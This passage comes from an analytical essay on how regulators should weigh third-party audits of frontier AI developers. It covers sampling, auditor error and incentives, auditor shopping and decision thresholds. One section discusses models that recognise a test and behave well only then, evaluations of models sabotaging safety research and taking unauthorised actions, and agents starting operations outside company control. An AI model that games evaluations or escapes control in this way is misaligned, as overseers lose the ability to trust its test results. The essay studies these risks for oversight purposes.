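To keep the probability at 0.8, the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the object, from 5 checks for 10 parts to 40 for 80. The problem is worst when defects are rare. If a fifth of the parts are defective whatever the object's size, five checks on an 80-part object still give a probability of 0.76.

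Bańka and Chudziak tested this on sets of factual claims from two public collections, not on AI developers. They checked the claims against the collections' own labels, which they treated as always correct, so the close match between their experiments and the formula mostly confirms the arithmetic. The arithmetic also applies to any random sample from a complete list, such as five safety controls out of a developer's 80, but the assumptions that checks are perfect and that every part matters equally do not hold there.

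Auditor error further weakens the evidence from a sample. Suppose the auditor checks 40 of 80 controls, has the usual illustrative error rates, and makes mistakes on different controls independently. With even priors, passing all 40 raises the probability that every control works to 0.66, rather than the 0.80 it would reach without auditor error. Because the auditor wrongly fails one working control in 20, a developer whose controls all worked would have only a 13% chance of passing. An auditor who checks many controls therefore has to re-examine each apparent fault before failing the developer.

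A developer could exploit the formula by padding its list of controls with simple ones that are sure to work. In the experiments, increasing the number of parts from 10 to 80 raised the share of all objects that passed from 61% to 94%, even though a pass had become much weaker evidence.

How the auditor chooses the sample can matter more than its size. If incident reports show that any defects must be among 10 of the 80 controls, passing five random checks within those 10 again raises the probability to 0.82. If the company chooses the sample and knows which controls work, a pass leaves the probability at 0.50. The auditor also needs a complete list to choose from. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking for omissions by tracking how the company used its computing power, sampling its logs at random, comparing its public and private documents, and protecting employees who report that something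 is missing.

### Models that recognise a test

A faulty model that recognises a test and behaves well for it can pass when it should fail. A sound model behaves well whether or not it recognises the test, so recognition raises the false pass rate without raising the true pass rate.

Suppose a quarter of faulty systems detect the audit and behave well during it, while the auditor still passes 40% of the rest. The false pass rate rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55, and a pass raises the probability that the developer meets the standard to only 0.68. More tests of the same kind can't bring the false pass rate below 0.25.

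The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to measure how often models can tell they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. The institute found no sabotage, but acknowledged that it might miss a model that sabotages research only when confident that nobody will notice.

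A realistic setting removes only some of the clues that a model is being tested. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the institute's simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion undermines a test less, since a model would probably also be suspicious of the same task in real use. This is reasonable if real users give models such tasks, but the argument is weaker for dangers that nobody has yet met outside a test.

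The institute's later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), compared eight models in simulated security exercises. Anthropic's newer models took far fewer unauthorised actions than its Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment. The institute couldn't say with confidence how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of alignment if the model would behave just as well because it suspected a test.

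Recognising a test can also cause a model to fail wrongly, because a model that believes the people and systems around it are simulated may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, partly because some models also describe their surroundings as simulated when they are in real use. Recognition therefore weakens a fail as evidence less than it weakens a pass.

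Auditors can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but finding none proves little. Souly and colleagues recorded no mentions of testing by GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report on Transluce's experiment on who a model believes it is talking to. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or the possibility of a test in under 3% of their reasoning, but their answers still changed.

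Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both records of ordinary use and staged tests, because a model is less likely to identify ordinary use as a test, and staged tests can cover dangers that haven't yet arisen. Only the company has the records of ordinary use, so sampling them depends on access.

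### When a pass expires

A pass applies to the system as it was when the auditor tested it. Developers keep changing their models, safety filters and surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can also change so much in the 20 business days before release that the auditor has tested something quite different from the final product.

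An out-of-date pass is still worth something. In the illustrative example, a pass raises the probability that the monitor works from 0.69 to 0.84. If the developer then replaces the monitor with an entirely new one, the probability that the new one works is 0.71 × 0.95 + 0.29 × 0.30, or 0.76. This is still higher than 0.69 because the old monitor's pass made it more probable that this developer builds monitors that work.

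Changes to the company can also remove that benefit. Suppose, again for illustration, that each month there is a 5% chance of a change large enough to make the audit irrelevant, such as the loss of most of the safety staff. After a year, there is a 54% chance that no such change has happened. A regulator that can't tell whether one has happened should then put the probability that the developer meets the standard at 0.54 × 0.71 + 0.46 × 0.60, or 0.66. If the regulator knew that no such change had happened, it could keep the probability at 0.71.

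This is a good argument for the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Each finding would state the model version, safety settings and uses it covers, and which changes would require a new review. The company would warn the auditor of changes in advance, and a major change would suspend or downgrade the finding until the auditor had reviewed the system again. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

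AI companies update their systems far more often than most regulated industries do, and no one has agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review. If every small update suspended a pass, few passes would ever be in force, and companies might delay safety fixes to keep theirs. Auditors could reduce the risk of delay by listing in advance the kinds of fix that leave a finding in force.

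METR already ties some findings to a version or a period. It separately reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and included an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies it studied could plausibly start small operations outside the companies' control, but couldn't make them hard to shut down. METR expected the second part of that finding to become less true within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the work in late 2026. A regulator who still relied on that part in December would be ignoring METR's warning.

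### Facts about access that a regulator can check

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods they used. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, similarly asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of their work and, where feasible, to repeat it. Several of these facts leave records that a regulator could inspect:

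| What the auditor discloses | How the regulator could check it |
|---|---|
| Hours worked, by whom, and with which systems | The company's login and visitor records |
| Model version and safety settings | A digital fingerprint of the tested model, compared with the one in use |
| How many items the auditor checked, and who chose them | The full list of items and the method of selection |
| Requests that the company refused or answered late | A log of requests that both sides sign |
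| Redactions, and whether the conclusions depend on them | The unredacted report |

METR discloses some of this already. METR (2025) listed existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff as the private evidence behind its first review of an Anthropic risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Another reviewer could verify these figures, though they don't show that the answers were good.

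A company's refusal to give auditors access can itself be evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Suppose, with new illustrative figures, that developers that miss the standard refuse a certain request 30% of the time and those that meet it refuse 10% of the time. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the probability that the developer meets the standard was 0.71 after a pass, the refusal lowers it to 0.45. If the request would expose trade secrets and both kinds of developer refuse it equally often, a refusal doesn't change the probability. The log should record the company's reasons for refusing so that the regulator can distinguish these cases.

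Redactions are harder to judge without access to the full text. METR (2026) read the unredacted Opus 4.6 sabotage report and assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from its embedded evaluators' findings, but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo objects to any such right, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Unless a regulator has the power to read the unredacted report and judge each removal itself, it has to rely on the auditor to say whether the missing text would weaken the pass.

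## How payment, choice of auditor and selective publication change what a pass is worth

Good access helps a regulator only if the auditor reports what it finds. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to report less.

A false pass can come about in two ways: the auditor misses the fault, or the auditor notices it and passes the safeguard anyway. If *m* is the probability of a miss and *s* is the probability that an auditor who has noticed a fault still reports a pass, the false pass rate is

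*f* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

With *m* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.25, the rate is 0.40, the usual illustrative value. An auditor who misses only 5% of faults but is just as willing to overlook them has a rate of 0.29. An auditor of ordinary skill who never overlooks a fault has a rate of 0.20. The illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard after a pass is 0.74 with the more skilled auditor and 0.76 with the one who never overlooks a fault. Changing the rules around an audit can therefore be worth as much as hiring better auditors.

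### Why an auditor would overlook a fault

Auditors seldom have to lie to favour a developer. They can accept its explanation, call a fault minor or leave the awkward part out of scope. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

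An auditor can also have a financial reason to issue a false pass. Suppose, with new illustrative figures, that a client's future business is worth $3 million to the auditor and that reporting a fail makes losing it 50 percentage points more likely. An honest fail then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If exposure of a false pass would cost $20 million but has a 3% chance, the false pass costs $0.6 million on average. The false pass is no longer cheaper once the chance of exposure passes 7.5%, or once somebody other than the client decides who gets the next contract.

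A developer that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. In the earlier illustration, strict and lax auditors had an average false pass rate of 0.40. A developer that knows which firms are lax can always hire one of them, which makes the false pass rate 0.75, and a pass then raises the illustrative probability only to 0.64.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants that had to hire and pay a private firm for this audit. In 2009 and 2010, they worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random.

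Under the old system, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Low prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, which most of the plants were, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

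At the plants under the new rules, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

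Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect a check. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 41% within it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers would have found the same cluster if the plants had been adjusting their boilers to stay just under the limit.

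Across all pollutants, the results were as follows:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Lowest false pass rate that fits these figures | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Illustrative probability that an AI developer meets the standard after a pass, at that rate | 0.65 | 0.78 |

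Duflo and colleagues estimated that auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant under the old rules, and found that the new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Only 44% of readings were actually over the limit, so auditors passed at least 29 in every 44 of those, or 65%. The true rate was higher if auditors also reported some compliant readings as over the limit.

Better auditors don't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones.

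The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner wastewater. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. The researchers' report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second trial that more than doubled government inspections. That trial produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution.

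The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Two findings hint that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks each helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on one another. If rechecks were the only change, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and a plant could get around a fixed fee by paying the auditor on the side.

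### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But AI auditors have the same incentive to keep their clients, and it may be stronger. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit would lose about 7% of its work if one client left. An AI auditor with four equal clients would lose 25%.

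Central payment should carry over easily to AI audits. A regulator could charge every developer a levy and pay auditors from it, as the researchers recommended for Gujarat. Random assignment is harder because it requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that differences in their methods make results hard to compare. A random draw might assign a biosecurity specialist to check a company's monitoring software, which would not be useful. The regulator could instead appoint a suitable auditor itself, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

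The government could also assess the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies, this could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also points out a risk in a framework that would have a federal agency evaluate models before release. Developers could release their models anyway if the agency missed its deadline, so an independent assessor without enough staff would provide little protection.

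Rechecking 20% of the claims within each audit is more promising than rechecking 20% of the audits. With five developers each audited once a year, rechecking 20% of the audits would cover only one a year, which is too few to reveal much about any auditor. If an audit contains 30 claims and three are wrong, for example, a second team that rechecks six at random has a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. Most findings about an AI company are harder to repeat than a pollution reading, so the developer would have to preserve the version of the system that the auditor tested.

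Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because a regulator would read the audit reports and could punish them by cutting off their electricity. Under the White House accord, the reports go to the company's own board, so even honest audits might change developers' behaviour less.

### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, because most large ones are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is stronger evidence that payment influences ratings than a gap alone, which might only reflect different methods.

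Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one credit rating agency judged complex bundles of debt of the kind involved in the 2008 financial crisis. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency already had the skill to make better judgements, so hiring more skilled analysts would not have solved the problem.

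A regulator could use the first design by having an auditor it pays and one the developer pays examine the same safeguard. If the developer-paid auditors consistently gave more favourable results, especially for large clients, the regulator would have good reason to discount their passes.

### Hiring three auditors and publishing one report

A developer can also weaken a pass without influencing any auditor. Suppose it hires three, each with the illustrative error rates, and publishes only the most favourable report. If the safeguard is broken and the auditors' errors are independent, all three will fail it with probability 0.6^3, or about 0.22. The developer therefore gets at least one pass to publish with probability

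1 − 0.6^3 = 0.78

If the safeguard works, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.05^3, or almost 1. The published pass has a likelihood ratio for E of about 1/0.78, or 1.3, compared with 2.4 for a single audit, even if all three auditors are honest.

| Auditors hired in secret | False pass rate of the published report | Likelihood ratio for E | Illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard |
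|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The figures are the same if the developer hires auditors one at a time, up to the same maximum, and stops at the first pass. With no maximum, a developer with a broken safeguard would need 2.5 audits on average to get a pass. At $300,000 each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit, they would cost $750,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

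The two unpublished reports could be passes or fails. If the regulator saw all three reports, its illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard would be 0.80 after three passes, 0.47 after two passes and one fail, and 0.12 after one pass and two fails.

Shared blind spots make this kind of shopping less effective, because an auditor who thinks like the last one will probably give the same answer. With the earlier illustrative blind spot, which covers a quarter of broken safeguards, the chance of at least one false pass from three auditors is 0.62, compared with 0.78 if their errors were independent. A developer that wanted an undeserved pass would therefore do better to hire auditors who are as different as possible, and so would a regulator that wanted the truth, as long as it read every report.

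When there was only one audit, hiding a fail doesn't make a published pass weaker evidence, because a broken safeguard still passes 40% of the time. But the regulator can't tell a developer that hid a fail from one that was never audited. METR's pilot study of risks inside several AI companies gave participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without publicity. METR says its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced this choice. Companies might not have taken part without the option, but it makes a company's absence from the study hard to interpret.

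### Registering audits in advance

Medical researchers deal with selective publication by registering trials before they begin, and the same remedy would work for audits. Before an audit starts, the developer would file the auditor's name, the condition to be tested, the version of the system and a date for the report. The regulator would give no weight to a pass from an unregistered audit.

If the register then shows one audit and one pass, the false pass rate is 0.40 again and the likelihood ratio returns to 2.4. If it shows three audits, the regulator can ask for all three reports and use them together. Developers could still hire as many auditors as they liked, and those that expected to pass would have a good reason to hire several.

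A missing report is also evidence. Suppose, with new illustrative figures, that developers abandon 5% of audits that would have passed and 80% of those that would have failed. A missing report then lowers the probability that the developer meets the standard from 0.60 to 0.30. The register should record why each audit stopped, because an audit that stopped when the auditor ran out of staff is not evidence about the safeguard.

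Registration does not stop a developer from hiring a consultant for a private rehearsal, learning which tests the safeguard fails, and registering the official audit afterwards. This is harmless, even useful, if the developer then fixes the safeguard, but it is a problem if the developer only adjusts it to pass those tests. Forbidding rehearsals would discourage companies from looking for their own faults, so it seems better to keep some of the official tests secret.

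### The dispute over Anthropic's evaluators

In autumn 2026, most of the argument about auditors' independence concerned Anthropic, which had given outsiders more access than its competitors had. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It argues that evaluators need deep access because some evidence about risk is too sensitive to publish.

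Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how hard that standard is to meet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly for its work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither exists yet.

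The arrangement with METR raises different concerns. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees work inside Anthropic, which has no veto over their conclusions. But Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

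*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest, for example if an auditor had lived with or dated someone at the client.

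METR's published work is some evidence against the view that it simply approves whatever Anthropic does. It raised doubts about the company's warning threshold and criticised the public claim that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. But an auditor that is frank about wording and timing might still be reluctant to report something that would stop a release, and nothing METR has published so far tests whether it would be.

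In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends less on how much the evaluators can see today than on what happens after a finding that would cost Anthropic a lot of money. If the company can end the arrangement or choose other evaluators next year, the evaluators have to weigh each such finding against their future access.

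Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains more broadly that the White House accord calls for outside assessment without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to undergo independent quality review, and thinks a firm that audits controls it helped design deserves scrutiny. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules, so the case for accreditation, which didn't keep auditors honest in Gujarat, needs a close look. But anyone can confirm the gaps in the accord by reading it.

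The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. On this view, an independent auditor isn't enough if the developer decides what the audit covers.

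In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions whether there is yet much to audit. Companies don't make standard claims about safety that an outsider can cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence published so that safety standards don't have to rest on private judgement. Publication would also make an auditor's incentives matter less, because other experts could check the reasoning. Publication doesn't help with the evidence that Anthropic considers too sensitive to release.

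### Reputation, liability and access

Defenders of private auditing argue that an auditor caught approving unsafe systems would lose its reputation and then its business. Fortune (2026) published a similar argument for the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would create a market for independent verification. On this view, verification could become a trusted sign of safety, just as financial audits became an expected sign of corporate credibility.

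An auditor's reputation helps protect the public if buyers want accurate auditors and can recognise them. In Gujarat, the plants were the buyers, and many of the auditors whom the regulator rated most highly had cut back or closed their audit businesses because accurate reports didn't pay. Duflo and colleagues thought that the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest plants might care more about their reputations, but had no data on them. The same might be true of METR and Apollo Research. Reputation would protect the public better if regulators, insurers or large customers chose the auditor, since they lose more from a false pass than from a fail.

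A developer that is liable for severe harm has a reason to hire a competent auditor, because it wants to know which of its safeguards are broken, but it doesn't have the same reason to tell the regulator. Liability could make auditor shopping worse if the law included a safe harbour that protected developers from lawsuits once they passed an audit, because a pass would then be valuable whether or not it was true. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability without a blanket safe harbour as the backstop for other obligations, and as the hardest part to define.

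Unless a law compels developers to cooperate, they control access, and an auditor who insisted on complete independence might see nothing. This is a good reason to accept arrangements like METR's for now, even though the dependence isn't harmless, since a report from a somewhat dependent auditor with deep access can be worth more than one from an independent auditor who has seen only the public product. It also suggests that a law should first let the regulator compel access, because the regulator could then choose who receives it.

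### Incentives that a regulator can measure

Nobody can directly observe how much an auditor wants to please a client. Several facts that affect it leave a record:

| Fact | What the auditor or developer would disclose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fee share | The client's payments and free services as a share of the auditor's income | Business that the auditor hopes to win later |
| Appointment | Who chose the auditor, who can end the contract, and why earlier contracts ended | Informal pressure during the audit |
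| Repeat business | Previous audits for this client, and any other work the auditor sells to it or buys from it | Deals through related companies |
| Staff moves | People who have moved between the two organisations, in either direction | Friendships and shared housing |
| Right to publish | Who may delay, edit or redact the report, and each time they did | Findings that the auditor softened without being asked |

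A disclosure form that covered only cash payments would give a misleading picture of both of Anthropic's main evaluators. Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic may supply a small share of its income, but Accenture also depends on Anthropic's products. AI companies have given METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

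The right to publish is the easiest of these to check because it is in the contract. In its pilot study, METR sent companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. A regulator could ask for the draft and compare it with the final version.

A regulator can't convert these facts directly into a false pass rate. For instance, no one has measured how much an AI auditor's false pass rate rises when one client supplies half its income. But a regulator could measure the effect of payment and choice without knowing which safeguards really work. If it assigned auditors to a random half of safeguards and let developers choose for the rest, the two halves would be about equally sound, so a higher pass rate where developers chose would show how much choice inflates the results. In Gujarat, auditors reported 83%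 of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 15 percentage points fewer under the new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, a regulator would need roughly 125 independent results in each half. There are only a handful of developers, so it would have to count results on individual claims. Claims about the same company tend to pass or fail together, so it would need more than 125 in each half.

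## What a regulator should do with the result

In the illustrative example, a pass raises the probability that the developer meets the standard from 0.60 to 0.71. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### How sure a regulator needs to be

Suppose the regulator can either rely on the pass and approve the developer, or decline. Let G be the gain from approving a developer that meets the standard, and L the loss from approving one that doesn't, both compared with declining. If *p* is the probability that the developer meets the standard, approval is worth *p*G − (1 − *p*)L on average. This is positive when

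*p* > L / (L + G)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.90. The illustrative 0.71 is well below that, and so is the 0.83 that even a perfect auditor of this safeguard could justify.

Doctors have used the same formula since the 1970s, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The threshold varies greatly with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because delay can kill, but would want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

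The posterior odds that the system is safe are also the largest ratio of loss to gain at which it makes sense for a regulator to rely on the pass. After the illustrative pass, these odds are about 2.5, so the regulator should approve only if the loss from a wrong approval is less than 2.5 times the gain from a right one.

The loss from a wrong approval should be an average over all the deficient developers that might win approval, most of which will never cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $9 billion and a deficient developer has a 1% chance of causing one. The loss is then $90 million, and if a correct approval gains $10 million, the threshold is 0.90. A regulator who used the full $9 billion as the loss would get a threshold of 0.999 and approve almost no developers. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, where doctors count an outcome twice if they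 include it in both the definition of a disease and the harm it does.

Choosing the ratio of loss to gain is a value judgement. Auditors have no special authority to make it, so the regulator should choose the ratio and publish it before any report arrives.

### Better auditors and better tests

The regulator could look for a more accurate auditor or a more demanding test. A sharper test is one that fewer deficient developers would deserve to pass. In the usual illustrative example, 30% of them have a working safeguard. Suppose a broader test, covering the monitor, the night staff and the authority to halt a run, cuts that share to 5%. The table shows the illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard after a pass:

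| | False pass rate of 0.40 | False pass rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test: 30% of deficient developers meet the tested condition | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Sharper test: 5% of deficient developers meet it | 0.76 | 0.93 |

Only the better auditor and the sharper test together clear 0.90. With the usual test, the better auditor still honestly passes deficient developers whose safeguards work. With the sharper test, most deficient developers fail, but the usual auditor passes 40% of those failures. The better auditor alone multiplies the likelihood ratio of a pass by 1.7, the sharper test alone by 1.3, and the two together by 5.8.

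A pass must have a likelihood ratio of 6 to raise the illustrative prior from 0.60 to 0.90. This is impossible if the auditor's false pass rate is above about 0.15, however good the test is, or if more than about 16% of deficient developers meet the tested condition, however good the auditor is. A regulator who spends the whole budget on either the test or the auditor will therefore fail to reach 0.90.

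The same arithmetic shows which inputs are worth measuring next, namely those whose plausible values would lead to different decisions. With the usual test, any false pass rate from 0.05 to 0.75 gives a posterior between 0.64 and 0.81, so the regulator would decline whatever the measured rate. With the sharper test, the same range gives 0.65 to 0.93, so measuring the auditor's rate could determine the decision. This regulator should redesign the test first, then pay to measure the auditor with planted faults.

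The sharpness of a test is hard to measure because there are so few frontier developers. A regulator can still estimate it by listing the ways a developer could miss the standard and asking which would leave the tested condition intact. If the list has 20 equally likely entries, a figure of 5% means that only one of them would do so. People will disagree about the list, but they can see what is missing from it.

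### When an audit is worth ordering

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what doctors do. Pauker and Kassirer expressed this as two further thresholds, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives from the treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test. The test can change the decision only if the probability of disease lies between the two, because below the lower threshold even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and above the upper one the doctor would treat even after a negative result.

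With the illustrative auditor and an approval threshold of 0.90, an audit can change the approval decision only if the regulator's prior is between 0.85 and 0.98. The developer in the example starts at 0.60, so the audit can't get it approved. If approval were the only decision at stake, the audit would be a waste of money.

A fail can still change what the regulator does, because it lowers the illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard to 0.21. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million and always finds any breach, and finding a breach is worth $10 million. Inspecting is then worthwhile when that probability is below one half, so the regulator would not inspect at 0.60 but would after a fail.

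Of the 10,000 imagined developers, 2,205 fail the audit. Inspecting those that fail costs about $11 billion and uncovers 1,740 breaches, which is worth $17.4 billion. The net gain is $6.4 billion, or about $640,000 per audit. On these illustrative figures, a basic audit would be worth ordering at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated it would cost, even though passing it would never be enough for approval. The calculation leaves out the benefit of approving developers that an inspection clears. Including it would make inspections worthwhile more often.

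A regulator who inspects only after a fail would miss more than half of the deficient developers, since 2,260 of the 4,000 in the example pass the audit. The regulator should therefore also inspect a random sample of the developers that pass, which would help show how often the auditor is wrong.

### Accepting, repeating or inspecting

A regulator should accept a pass when the posterior exceeds the threshold or when little depends on the decision. It might reasonably use an illustrative posterior of 0.71 to decide which developer to visit last.

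If the posterior falls short, the regulator could ask for a second audit. In the example, passes on different safeguards can solve the problem, but repeating the same test can't, because any number of passes on this safeguard leaves the probability at or below 0.83. Suppose four auditors each test a different safeguard, their errors are unrelated, the safeguards are otherwise unrelated, and each test has the usual illustrative figures. Four passes then raise the probability to 0.91. However, a developer that meets the standard has a 28% chance of failing at least one of the four tests, so the regulator needs a way to recheck fails before acting on them.

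Direct inspection makes more sense when the stakes are high or the regulator doubts that any private auditor would report what it found. The regulator should discount inspectors' findings in the same way, because they make mistakes too. Inspectors also need legal powers, such as a right of entry, that often don't exist yet. Rugaber and colleagues reported Trump's suggestion that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" under the White House accord, which is far from a staff of inspectors with those powers.

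### When governments do the auditing themselves

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Eight were American: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at power grids and at government contractors. The ninth was the European Union's regime for large online platforms. The paper divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

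Public bodies did more of the work when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more when a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to test each one, and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

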